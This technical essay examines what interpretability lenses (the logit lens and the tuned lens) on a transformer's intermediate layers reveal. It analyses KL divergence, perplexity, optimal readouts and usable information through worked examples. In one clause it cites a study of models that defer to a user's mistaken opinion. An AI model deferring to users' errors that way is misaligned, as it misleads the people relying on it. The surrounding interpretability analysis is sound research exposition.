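# What agreement with a language model's final output shows about a lens on its intermediate layers

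## Lenses and the scores used to judge them

A large language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Nearly all such models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Researchers can study what happens partway through the stack with a lens, a tool that takes little compute. A lens turns the vector of numbers that the model holds after a middle layer into a ranking of vocabulary tokens, which a person can read. Researchers usually judge a lens by how closely its ranking, or the probabilities behind the ranking, match the model's final prediction. This match is easy to measure, but it is much less clear what it shows about the middle layers.

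### From hidden state to prediction

At each token position, after each layer, a transformer holds one vector, the hidden state. In the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, this vector has 1,600 entries, the stack has 48 layers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. A layer does not replace the hidden state. It computes a correction and adds it on:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

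Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state that enters layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell(h_\ell)$ is the residual update that the layer adds to it. The hidden state at any depth is therefore the token's initial vector plus the updates from all earlier layers. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) write out this sum in *Surrogate Fidelity*, and researchers call it the residual stream.

After the last layer, a fixed normalization step rescales the summed vector. The unembedding, a fixed matrix $W_U$ with one column per vocabulary token, then gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, which form the final output distribution.

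Because every layer only adds, the model's logits have a simple expression from any starting layer:

$$\text{logits} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{\ell'=\ell}^{L} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big)\, W_U$$

The logit lens deletes the sum:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\, W_U$$

This is the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing.

### The logit lens and where it breaks

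The blogger nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020). Most work on transformer internals at the time dealt with attention, the mechanism that moves information between token positions. nostalgebraist instead looked at the model's best guess after each layer, and in GPT-2 these guesses were surprisingly sensible. For example, when the input was a sentence from the GPT-3 paper cut off at "model with 175", the readout at an intermediate layer was "million", which is wrong (the paper has "billion") but plausible. nostalgebraist also measured the rank that each layer's readout gave to the model's eventual top token, and the readout's KL divergence from the final output distribution. By both measures, the readouts generally got closer to the final output in later layers.

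Nothing guarantees that a model's intermediate layers use the same coordinates as its final layer. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its hidden states arbitrarily at every layer. It would lose no information, but the logit lens would return garbage. He gave two reasons why GPT-2 tends to keep its coordinates stable. Each layer adds its update to the vector, which makes it easy to leave the coordinates unchanged, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. These reasons only suggest a tendency, and some models don't follow it.

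In 2021 nostalgebraist found that the logit lens extracted little of use from GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. Keeping the model's last layer as part of the lens helped only partly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions on GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. It also reports that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the *input* token, the one the model had just read. In GPT-2 the early readouts almost never look like the input. The same formula can therefore give a guess about the next word in one model and repeat the current word in another, so a reader has to know which kind of model it was applied to before interpreting the readout.

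Belrose and colleagues traced the failures to two assumptions in the formula. The first is that the remaining layers' updates can reasonably be replaced with zero. If those layers add a large constant on average, deleting their updates gives the final normalization and unembedding a vector unlike any they normally receive. The second is that a direction in the hidden state means the same thing at every depth. But the statistics of hidden states drift across layers, often changing sharply at the end, and a few entries with enormous variance can appear partway through (two appear at layer 4 of Pythia 12B). The software documentation for FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens* says that representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from one layer to the next.

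### The tuned lens

The repair that Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023 is to learn the correction. For each layer $\ell$, the tuned lens has a square matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, which it applies before the usual formula:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training starts with $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ at zero. At that point the tuned lens *is* the logit lens, so any difference between the two comes from what the training found. The model itself stays frozen, unembedding included. Training then adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize

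$$\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q_\ell(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $p$ is the final output distribution for the context $x$, $q_\ell$ is the readout at layer $\ell$, and $D_{KL}$ is a measure of mismatch defined below. The procedure is light: 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, under an hour for a full set of lenses on a machine with eight GPUs.

The tuned lens learns to reproduce the model's own output, including its mistakes, rather than to predict the word that actually came next in the text. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training would not reward the lens for learning facts that the model had not learned, a known risk with probes (small classifiers that researchers train on hidden states to detect some property). That is a good reason, but the choice also means that people later judge the tuned lens by the same quantity it was trained on.

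A linear shortcut map is a lens that uses regression to predict a later hidden state from an earlier one. The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), uses the average derivative of the final hidden state with respect to the intermediate one.

### Bits, perplexity and KL divergence

The scores use a little information theory. Here $p$ is the final output distribution, $q$ is a readout, and logarithms are to base 2, so the unit is the bit.

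- Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$, measures how uncertain $p$ is.
- Cross-entropy, $H(p,q) = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 q(v)$, is the average surprise of someone who expects $q$ when tokens really come from $p$.
- KL divergence, $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = H(p,q) - H(p)$, is the part of that surprise due to holding the wrong distribution. It is zero only when the two are identical.
- Perplexity is 2 raised to the cross-entropy. A perplexity of 4 corresponds to the uncertainty of a fair choice among four tokens.

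Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 while the readout gives each of them 1/4. The entropy of the model's output is 1.75 bits. The cross-entropy is 2 bits, because the readout gives every token a surprisal of 2 bits. The KL divergence is the difference between the two, 0.25 bits. The perplexity is 4, compared with about 3.36 for a readout that matched the model.

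This readout is uninformative because it would be the same for any context, yet its KL divergence from the model's output is only a quarter of a bit. The divergence is small because the model's output distribution is also spread out. A KL value means little on its own; interpreting it requires knowing how uncertain the model was and how well a constant guess would have done.

Nobody knows the true distribution of the next token in real text, so researchers estimate cross-entropy from the tokens that actually follow. If the first of the four tokens comes next, the readout has a loss of 2 bits and the model has a loss of 1. Papers report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average loss over a large sample.

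### The scores in use

These are the ones that matter here:

- **KL to the final output** averages $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)$ over many contexts, separately for each layer.
- **Perplexity by layer** scores each layer's readout against the token that really came next in the text, so a readout can do well on it without copying the model.
- **Marginal bias** averages $p$ and $q_\ell$ over all contexts *before* taking the KL divergence between them, and so detects a lens that favours certain tokens across the board.
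- **Top-k agreement** counts how often the model's top token is among the first $k$ tokens of the readout.
- **The r-squared of a linear shortcut map** is the share of the variance in a later hidden state that the map predicts, a comparison of vectors in which no token distribution appears.

The logit lens is six years old and the tuned lens three, and both are still in use. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, applied the tuned lens to models that predict the amino acids in proteins, and measured KL to the final output and top-1 overlap at each layer. From the two curves they inferred that later layers mostly adjust confidence and seldom change the predicted token. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), a study of models that defer to a user's mistaken opinion, trained its tuned lenses with the 2023 loss unchanged. *Dancing Tokens on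 the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) records the logit lens's entropy for every generated token, along with its KL to the last layer and the depth at which its top token stops changing.

How much the choice of lens matters depends on the purpose. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports how often each lens's top token was the correct next token, over 204,800 tokens in a twelve-layer model. The tuned lens did better through the early and middle layers, with 9.0% against the logit lens's 3.0% after the first layer and 24.6% against 17.0% after the eighth. At the last layer both scored 39.0%, the model's own accuracy. But better agreement with the output did not help in *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which fed entropy, cross-entropy, token rank and similar features from both lenses to a classifier that predicted whether a model's answer to a trivia question was right.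 On all three Llama models where both lenses were tried, the classifier's accuracy differed by less than half a percentage point between them.

### Four claims that a good score may seem to support

Suppose a lens at some middle layer scores well. Readers may take that score as support for any of these claims:

1. The lens predicts the output.
2. The information is in the hidden state.
3. The readout shows what the layer represents.
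4. The model uses what the readout shows.

They are in order of strength, and it is easy to slide down the list without noticing.

The score measures how well the lens predicts the model's final output, at least on text like the test sample. That is enough for some purposes. For example, an engineer who wants to save computation by stopping the model early only needs to know that the early answer will usually match the final one.

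A good score usually reflects information in the hidden state, because the lens applies the same rule to every context, so any variation in its readouts between contexts must come from the hidden state. The part that stays the same could come from the lens itself, as with the uninformative readout above, but a control experiment can check for this. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports one that used text from small random processes with known next-token probabilities. On Qwen 3.5 9B, lenses fitted to shuffled or random targets kept a high KL divergence at every layer, so fitting alone could not produce a good score.

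A bad score, however, is poor evidence that information is missing. On ARC, a set of school science questions, *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a linear probe recovered answer information at much earlier layers than the logit lens did. The rotation argument from 2020 had already shown how this could happen.

The same point complicates comparisons between models. *Lngram* (2026), which adds a memory component to a language model, reports a lower logit-lens KL than the baseline across most middle and later layers, and concludes that information relevant to the prediction enters the network earlier. That may be right, but the curve would look the same if both models held that information equally early and the new one stored it in coordinates closer to those the unembedding uses.

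The claim about what a layer represents is less certain, because two lenses can read the same hidden state and disagree. In the early layers that *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) examined, the tuned lens's top tokens were mostly very common ones, while the logit lens's were mostly from outside the thousand most common. The two lists can't both be faithful accounts of what those layers represent. Choosing the lens with the better KL identifies the list closer to the final output, which may not be the more faithful one. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) also argues that if English words top the readout while a model processes another language, that alone doesn't show that the computation runs in English. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues warn that the tuned lens's learned maps may obscure intermediate steps and return something resembling the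 final answer. Tests with known intermediate values can check for this directly.

No agreement score can establish whether the model *uses* what the readout shows, because every such score is measured without intervening on the model. A token that tops the readout at layer 10 may disappear after later updates, as *PatchLens* (2026) notes, and information that the model relies on may never reach the top of the ranking. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, applies the logit lens only to the last ten layers and treats the readouts as a sign of what can be decoded, not as direct causal evidence.

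To support a claim that the model uses what a lens reads out, someone has to change the hidden state and measure the effect. Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the hidden state that most affected the tuned lens's readout, erased each one by setting it to its average value, and measured how much the model's own output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction that affected the lens a lot and the model little, but even the directions that barely affected the lens had some measurable effect on the model. This is much better evidence of use than a low KL, but it concerns only the next-token output, where they measured the effect.

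## KL divergence to the final output

The tuned lens minimizes KL divergence to the final output in training, so this is the score on which it should look best. With the lens's input written out, the loss at layer $\ell$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_\ell(q) = \mathbb{E}_{X}\, D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid X)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid h_\ell(X))\big)$$

where $X$ is a context. The two distributions have different inputs. The model computes $p$ from the whole context, while the lens has to produce $q$ from a single vector. Much of what a KL value means follows from that difference.

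### The best possible readout

Suppose the lens could be any function of the hidden state, and not only an affine map. Which readout would minimize the loss? The answer below is a derivation from standard information theory, not an experimental finding, and it rests on four assumptions:

- The contexts come from one fixed distribution of text, and the loss is the true average over that distribution.
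- The hidden state is a deterministic function of the context.
- The token $Y$ is a draw from the model's own distribution $p(\cdot \mid X)$, not the token that really came next in the text.
- The lens has the hidden state at one position and no other input.

Let $\bar p(\cdot \mid h)$ be the average of the final output distributions over all contexts that share the hidden state $h$. For any readout $q$,

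$$\log\frac{p}{q} = \log\frac{p}{\bar p} + \log\frac{\bar p}{q}$$

The last term depends on the context only through $h$. Averaging it over the contexts that share $h$ therefore replaces $p$ with $\bar p$, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_\ell(q) = \mathbb{E}\,D_{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar p) + \mathbb{E}\,D_{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q)$$

Only the second term contains $q$, and it is zero exactly when $q = \bar p$. So the best readout is the average of the final distributions over the contexts that share the hidden state. The remaining term is the minimum divergence that any lens can achieve. It equals $H(Y \mid h) - H(Y \mid X)$, which is the mutual information $I(Y; X \mid h)$, or the number of bits that the full context adds about the output token once the hidden state is known.

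Probing research has an almost identical result. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed that a probe's cross-entropy equals the entropy of the label given the representation, plus the average KL divergence between the true label distribution and the probe's. A probe predicts a property like part of speech, whose true distribution is unknown, whereas a lens is compared with $p(\cdot \mid X)$, which the model outputs in full. A lens's KL divergence to the final output can therefore be measured, although $\bar p$ still can't be.

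### Two contexts with one hidden state

For example, a model with a two-token vocabulary might have the same hidden state at layer $\ell$ in two equally likely contexts, but a final distribution of (0.9, 0.1) in one and (0.1, 0.9) in the other. The best readout of that hidden state is the average, (0.5, 0.5). The average has an entropy of 1 bit and each final distribution has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the KL divergence is the difference, 0.53 bits.

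A more confident readout has a higher average loss. If the lens returned (0.9, 0.1), it would match the model exactly in one context and diverge from it by 2.54 bits in the other, for an average of 1.27 bits. The lens should hedge here because nothing in the hidden state distinguishes the two contexts.

In both contexts the model ends up 90% confident, because a later layer uses attention to bring in the deciding information from another position. The (0.5, 0.5) readout at this layer could be misread as a sign that the model is undecided. The 0.53 bits of divergence come from the information missing at this position, not from a flaw in the lens, so no amount of training the lens would remove them.

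Hedging can also change which token comes first, so a lens can be optimal by this score and still have a different top token from the model's. Suppose there are three tokens, and the model's final outputs in the two contexts are (0.6, 0, 0.4) and (0, 0.6, 0.4). The best readout is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), which ranks the third token first, although the model ranks it second in both contexts.

### Hidden states almost never coincide

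The problem with these examples is that different contexts almost never share exactly the same hidden state in a real transformer. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts give different final-layer vectors at the last position with probability one. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, random initial weights from a continuous distribution and a finite number of training steps. The squared distance between two prompts' vectors is then a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It can't be zero everywhere, because some weights give the two prompts different vectors.

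The theorem concerns the last layer, but Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions at other depths. They compared about 5 billion pairs from 100,000 prompts and found no collisions in any model or layer, using a threshold of one millionth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 apart halfway through the model and 0.620 apart after the last layer.

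If no two contexts share a state, then $\bar p$ is an average over one context, and the floor is zero. An unrestricted decoder could work out the prompt from the hidden state, run the model on it and report the exact output. An algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues recovered 20-token prompts exactly from the hidden states at every position of one layer of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. Recovering the prompt from the final vector alone is possible in principle, though they leave an efficient method to future work.

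An unrestricted lens would therefore have a KL close to zero at nearly every layer, and we would learn nothing about any layer from it. A tuned lens's KL is informative only because the lens is restricted to affine maps.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the right vocabulary for this. Their motivating case is an intercepted message in code. By Shannon's measure, the encrypted message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, since unlimited computation could decrypt it. For anyone with limited computation it is useless. So they fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed decoders and define

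$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(Y \mid h)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the best score available without the hidden state, and $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the *usable* information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, these become Shannon entropy and mutual information. Enlarging $\mathcal{V}$ never raises $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h)$.

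For the tuned lens, $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of maps that apply an affine transformation and then the model's own normalization and unembedding. The lowest KL it can reach at layer $\ell$ is $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h_\ell) - H(Y \mid X)$, where the second term is the same at every layer. So if the lenses at layers 10 and 20 are both perfectly trained, and the KL is one bit lower at layer 20, then layer 20 holds one more bit of usable information about the output.

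KL divergence to the final output usually falls with depth. Processing a message can't add Shannon information to it, but it can add usable information, as decryption does. A drop in KL between two layers therefore shows that the model has put information about the output into a form an affine map can read, though the earlier layer may already have contained that information.

The choice of family is then a hypothesis about how the network stores information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) make this point about probes in *Conditional probing*. They use nearly the same family as the tuned lens (an affine map followed by a softmax) and say that the reasons for choosing a family have to come from outside the theory, so the mathematics alone does not justify using affine maps.

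### Three sources of an observed KL

Let $q^*$ be the best possible affine lens and $\hat q$ the one that training actually produced. The observed KL splits into three parts, none of them negative:

$$\mathcal{L}_\ell(\hat q) = \underbrace{I(Y; X \mid h_\ell)}_{\text{not there yet}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D_{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q^*)}_{\text{there, but not affinely readable}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}_\ell(\hat q) - \mathcal{L}_\ell(q^*)}_{\text{training error}}$$

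- **Information still to arrive** is what attention will bring to this position from other positions in later layers.
- **Information in an unreadable form** is in the hidden state already, but no affine map extracts it.
- **Training error** covers everything that separates the trained lens from the best one, including too few steps, too little text and the pull of weight decay.

Because hidden states almost never coincide, the information still to arrive is zero for a decoder with unlimited precision. It becomes a meaningful quantity once precision is limited, for instance by adding a little noise to the hidden state or by replacing "any function" with a strong but bounded decoder. Whether information counts as missing or merely unreadable then depends on where one sets the limit. Nikolaou and colleagues say that probes don't fail because information is missing. That is true in Shannon's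 sense, but the rest of the model couldn't easily use a difference of 0.001 between two long vectors.

The KL score can't distinguish the three sources. In the example with two contexts, the KL was 0.53 bits because the hidden state did not yet contain the deciding information. Now take a hidden state that does contain it, as two coordinates $a$ and $b$, each either +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely. The model's final output is (0.9, 0.1) when $a = b$ and (0.1, 0.9) when they differ. The decoder is an affine map followed by a softmax (the tuned lens also has a normalization step in between, left out here for simplicity). Flipping both signs leaves the model's output unchanged but reverses the sign of any weighted sum of $a$ and $b$. The best weight on both is therefore zero, so the decoder outputs (0.5, 0.5) and the KL is again 0.53 bits.

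Or suppose that the hidden state contains the answer in a single coordinate, but training has put no weight on that coordinate. The readout is still (0.5, 0.5), and the KL is still 0.53 bits.

Retraining the lens gives some idea of the training error. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a study of where adding a vector to the hidden state changes a model's behaviour, trained a new tuned lens for Pythia on 100 million tokens. It scored how well each layer's readouts picked up several families of facts. These layer-by-layer profiles correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 with those from EleutherAI's published lens. This suggests that training error isn't the main source of the curves' shape in Pythia, though the two lenses could share the same bias.

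A more flexible decoder can test whether a hidden state contains information that a lens can't read. The same study compared lenses with a nonlinear detection method. The tuned lens picked up facts at earlier layers than the logit lens, but a gap between linear and nonlinear detection remained. The hidden state apparently contained some of the information that the lens missed.

A flexible decoder can make a layer appear to contain more than it does, because the decoder can compute some of the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on the language model ELMo by comparing part-of-speech tagging with a control task. The control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing the labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with one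 hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so the added flexibility improved memorization far more than tagging.

What follows from this is in dispute. Pimentel and colleagues argue that one should always use the best-performing probe, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of the information in the representation. On their view there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the representation encoding it. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, reply that the difference is real. They write the probe's loss as

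$$H(p, q) = H(T) - I(T; R) + D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

for a label $T$ and representation $R$. A low loss can come from a representation rich in information or from a probe that has fitted the task well, and the KL term that would tell them apart is intractable. They recommend comparing against a control, but even that leaves an error made up of two such terms, which cancel only if the probe fits the real task and the control about equally well.

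When a lens is used to test whether the hidden state contains enough information to determine the output, Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use a stronger decoder is better. But a stronger decoder makes the lens a worse test of whether the model has already computed its output by that layer, because the decoder can do the remaining computation itself.

### What a KL near zero shows

A high KL could come from any of the three sources, but a KL near zero means all three are near zero, since none can be negative. Such a low KL therefore shows that, on text like the test sample, the hidden state determines the output distribution through a simple map.

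Pinsker's inequality uses the average KL to bound the average difference between the readout's probabilities and the model's. An average KL of 0.01 bits guarantees that the two differ by at most 0.06, on average, in the probability they give to any token or set of tokens. This bound is tight enough for tokens with high probability, but it hardly constrains the readout's probability for a token to which the model gives 1%.

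A KL near zero doesn't show what else the hidden state holds. Suppose a state has one coordinate $s$ that fixes the output and another, $c$, that records something unrelated to it. The best affine lens gives $c$ a weight of zero, so its readouts and KL would be the same without $c$, or with five hundred coordinates like it. Every term in the decomposition concerns the output token $Y$, so no value of the score is evidence about a quantity that doesn't help predict $Y$.

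Even when the KL is near zero, the remaining layers may still be doing useful work at this position. Later positions can read its hidden states through attention, so the model may be computing information for them that has no effect on the next token.

Training a lens to match the final output can make its readouts less interpretable on image inputs. Some models turn patches of an image into vectors and feed them to a language model alongside the text. *LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses with the usual KL loss on four such models and measured the share of image positions where the readout was interpretable. Averaged across layers, the tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points on one model and did worse on the other three. On the model that pairs OLMo with the image encoder CLIP, the tuned lens raised the share in early layers but lowered it by 31 to 44 points in layers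 24 to 31. A likely explanation is that the final distribution at an image position predicts the next token, which need not describe the patch, so it is the wrong target for a lens meant to show what the model represents about the image.

### Direction and averaging

KL divergence isn't symmetric, and the tuned lens uses $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, with the model's distribution first. The model's probability for each token therefore weights that token's term. The divergence is large when a readout gives a tiny probability to a token to which the model gives a high probability, which is why the optimum is an average that covers every context's likely tokens.

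The opposite direction, $D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, penalizes a readout for putting probability where the model puts none. The readout that minimizes it is proportional to the geometric mean of the final distributions instead of equal to their ordinary average. For the contexts that ended at (0.6, 0, 0.4) and (0, 0.6, 0.4), the usual loss gave (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), but the reversed loss gives (0, 0, 1), with all the probability on the one token that both contexts allow. These two readouts of the same hidden state, each optimal under its own loss, would give a reader very different impressions of which tokens were still likely at that layer.

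The usual direction of KL divergence also penalizes a readout only lightly for giving some probability to irrelevant tokens. Suppose a readout matches the model's output exactly, except that it scales every probability down by 1% and gives the freed 1% to one irrelevant token. The divergence is at most 0.015 bits, but wherever the model is nearly certain, the irrelevant token ranks second. People who use lenses often read several places down the list for a concept that the model might be representing, and KL divergence is least sensitive to errors in that part of the ranking.

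Averaging over tokens also hides how the divergence is distributed across positions. A mean of 0.5 bits could come from half a bit at every position, or from zero at nine positions in ten and 5 bits at the tenth. Many tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, such as the second half of a long word, and these can dominate the mean. If one token in a thousand is the end of a multi-step inference, and the readout is wrong by 5 bits on each of those, they add only 0.005 bits to the mean. Belrose and colleagues evaluated their lenses on 16.4 million tokens for each model, which makes the mean very precise but not more sensitive to rare positions.

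It would help if papers reported the KL divergence separately for the kind of position they study. For a lens meant for studying arithmetic, for example, they should report the KL divergence on arithmetic.

### The soft-label argument

Belrose and colleagues call their training target a soft label, meaning a full distribution rather than one correct token. They chose it so that training would not reward the lens for going beyond what the model has learned.

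This is a good argument that the measure helps keep outside facts out of the lens. If the model is wrong about a country's capital, a lens that returned the right one would have a higher KL divergence to the model's final output.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* reports that, on text from random processes with known probabilities, tuned-lens readouts at intermediate layers were closer to the true next-token distribution than the model's output was. The lens was trained only on the model's output, so the paper concludes that a nearly optimal prediction is readable in early to middle layers and that later layers move away from it, perhaps because patterns learned in pretraining override it.

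That may well be right, but the derivation of the best readout suggests that averaging may also contribute. The lens returns something like an average of the model's final distributions over contexts with similar hidden states. If the model's errors vary across these contexts, averaging cancels some of them, and the average will be closer to the truth than a typical single output. This is guaranteed when the contexts share the same true distribution, because KL divergence from a fixed distribution is convex. The averaging still happens when the lens is trained on soft labels, even though the lens then never learns from the true distribution directly.

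The larger gap in the argument is that "what the model has learned" covers all the layers, while people use a lens to make claims about one layer. Training a lens at layer 10 to match the final output can build into its matrix what layers 11 to 40 usually do. The lens can then produce predictions that draw only on what the model has learned but go well beyond what it has computed by layer 10.

A lens at the first layer can learn that the model usually predicts "States" after "United", and then output "States" from little more than the identity of the current token. The linear probe's 71.2% accuracy on random labels shows that even a linear decoder can memorize a good deal word by word. The shuffled-target control in the belief-state study addresses a different problem, that a lens could score well without any real signal. Here the current token is a real signal, but the lens rather than the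 model may have turned it into a prediction.

As a partial remedy, Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on a baseline (such as the word's initial embedding) together with the hidden state, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the hidden state. The difference is the usable information that the hidden state adds to the baseline. When they did this with RoBERTa, an older language model, an apparent loss of part-of-speech information in later layers mostly went away. The later layers had lost information that was already available from the word itself. The same subtraction would show how much of a lens's agreement comes from the current token, but not whether the lens had anticipated later layers.

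Anticipation matters most when the model works in steps. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of the country where the Rhône rises. At some middle layer the hidden state represents Switzerland, and a later layer turns this into Bern. If hidden states like this one usually precede the name of a capital in the training text, the loss is lower for a matrix that maps the Switzerland direction to "Bern", the France direction to "Paris", and so on. The lens would then display "Bern" at a layer where the model had identified only the country.

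The loss also penalizes the lens for showing "Switzerland". If the readout gives the token 10% and the final output gives it almost nothing, this adds about 0.15 bits to the loss, which training can eliminate by removing the token from the readout. Training can therefore hide a step that the model took, even though it doesn't push the lens to add facts the model lacks. Barez and colleagues accordingly describe the tuned lens as a tool for asking what the model is likely to predict, not what it is computing.

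## Perplexity layer by layer

KL divergence measures how far a lens's predictions are from the model's final output, while perplexity measures how well they predict the text. Both scores usually fall with depth, but they can rank lenses differently and even be lowest at different layers.

### Scoring against the text

For one context, let $r$ be the true distribution of the next token in the text, $p$ the final output distribution and $q$ the readout. The lens's cross-entropy against the text exceeds the model's by

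$$H(r,q) - H(r,p) = D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \sum_v \big(r(v)-p(v)\big)\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

If the text came from the model's own distribution, then $r = p$, the last term is zero for every lens, and the extra cross-entropy equals the KL divergence. For any other text, the two are equal only if the model's errors happen to cancel.

Suppose a text continues with either of two tokens equally often, but the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A lens at some middle layer gives them 0.5 each. The lens's cross-entropy is 1 bit and the model's is 1.74 bits, so their perplexities are 2 and 3.33. The lens has the better perplexity, yet the two disagree by 0.53 bits of KL divergence. A lens that reproduced the model's probabilities exactly would have a KL divergence of zero but a perplexity of 3.33.

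The scores should be closer than this on text like the model's training data, since pretraining pushes $p$ towards $r$. Belrose and colleagues used held-out pretraining text where they could. GPT-2 and BLOOM have no public validation set, so they used the Pile, a large public text collection, for these two models, and the gap could be wider for them.

Perplexity and KL to the final output would also rank the layers differently in the random-process experiments in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. The readouts closest to the true probabilities came from early to middle layers, and perplexity would rank those layers best because KL from the truth is cross-entropy minus a constant. KL to the final output always ranks the last layer best, because that layer's readout is the final output.

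Researchers can also score a lens against both independent answers and the model's final output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing transformer, uses a lens to get a move choice from each of 15 layers. It scores these choices on tactical puzzles, whose solutions don't depend on the network. It also measures how well each layer's move ranking correlates with the final layer's.

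### The published curves

For the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, Belrose and colleagues plotted perplexity against depth over their usual sample of 16.4 million tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout, and its curves varied less between independently trained models. They reported that perplexity tended strongly to fall from each layer to the next. *What do your logits know?* (2026) still uses their training settings and test sample size.

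These curves are easier to interpret in bits. A fall in perplexity from 32 to 16 is one bit, and so is a fall from 4 to 2, although the first looks eight times as large on a linear axis. A curve that drops steeply in the early layers and then looks almost flat for a long stretch may therefore reflect a fairly steady gain in information.

The curves also depend on whether the lens keeps the model's last layer, as in the extension that nostalgebraist tried on GPT-Neo. The logit lens then becomes

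$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell)\big)\,W_U$$

where $F_L$ is the last layer's update. The tuned lens can use the same extension after its affine map. Belrose and colleagues kept the last layer for GPT-Neo, left it out for Pythia, GPT-NeoX-20B, GPT-2 and OPT, and tried BLOOM 560M both ways. On BLOOM the tuned lens had substantially lower perplexity than the logit lens in either condition, so the learned map corrects something that the last layer does not.

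Keeping the last layer in the decoder changes what perplexity measures, so GPT-Neo's curve and Pythia's measure different things. The last layer is nonlinear, so the decoder can extract information that no affine map could, and it contains attention, so the decoder can use more than one position. A low perplexity then shows that one transformer layer is enough to get the prediction from these hidden states, which is a weaker claim than that an affine map can get it from one of them. For the state that enters the last layer, the extended logit lens does the same computation as the rest of the model, so its perplexity matches the model's by construction.

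### From a falling curve to a refined guess

Belrose and colleagues describe a language model as forming a latent prediction of the next token early on and improving it incrementally at each layer, a view they call iterative inference. One would expect perplexity to fall smoothly if this were true, but also if the model worked in many other ways.

Here is a made-up example. The next token is "yes" or "no", according to the majority of three random votes earlier in the text, and the model always gets it right. Its first three layers each copy one vote into the hidden state at the final position. The fourth layer counts them. Now fit the best affine lens after each layer:

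| Votes in the hidden state | Lowest cross-entropy (bits) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

(The last two rows are limits that an affine lens can approach arbitrarily closely.) The curve falls at every step and reaches its minimum before the model has counted any votes. Until the fourth layer, the model only stores votes, and the guesses about the majority come from the lens. A model that kept a running estimate of the majority and revised it with each vote would produce the same curve, so the curve can't be used to distinguish the two models. Perplexity will fall across separately fitted decoders whenever later hidden states hold more usable information about the output, however the model works.

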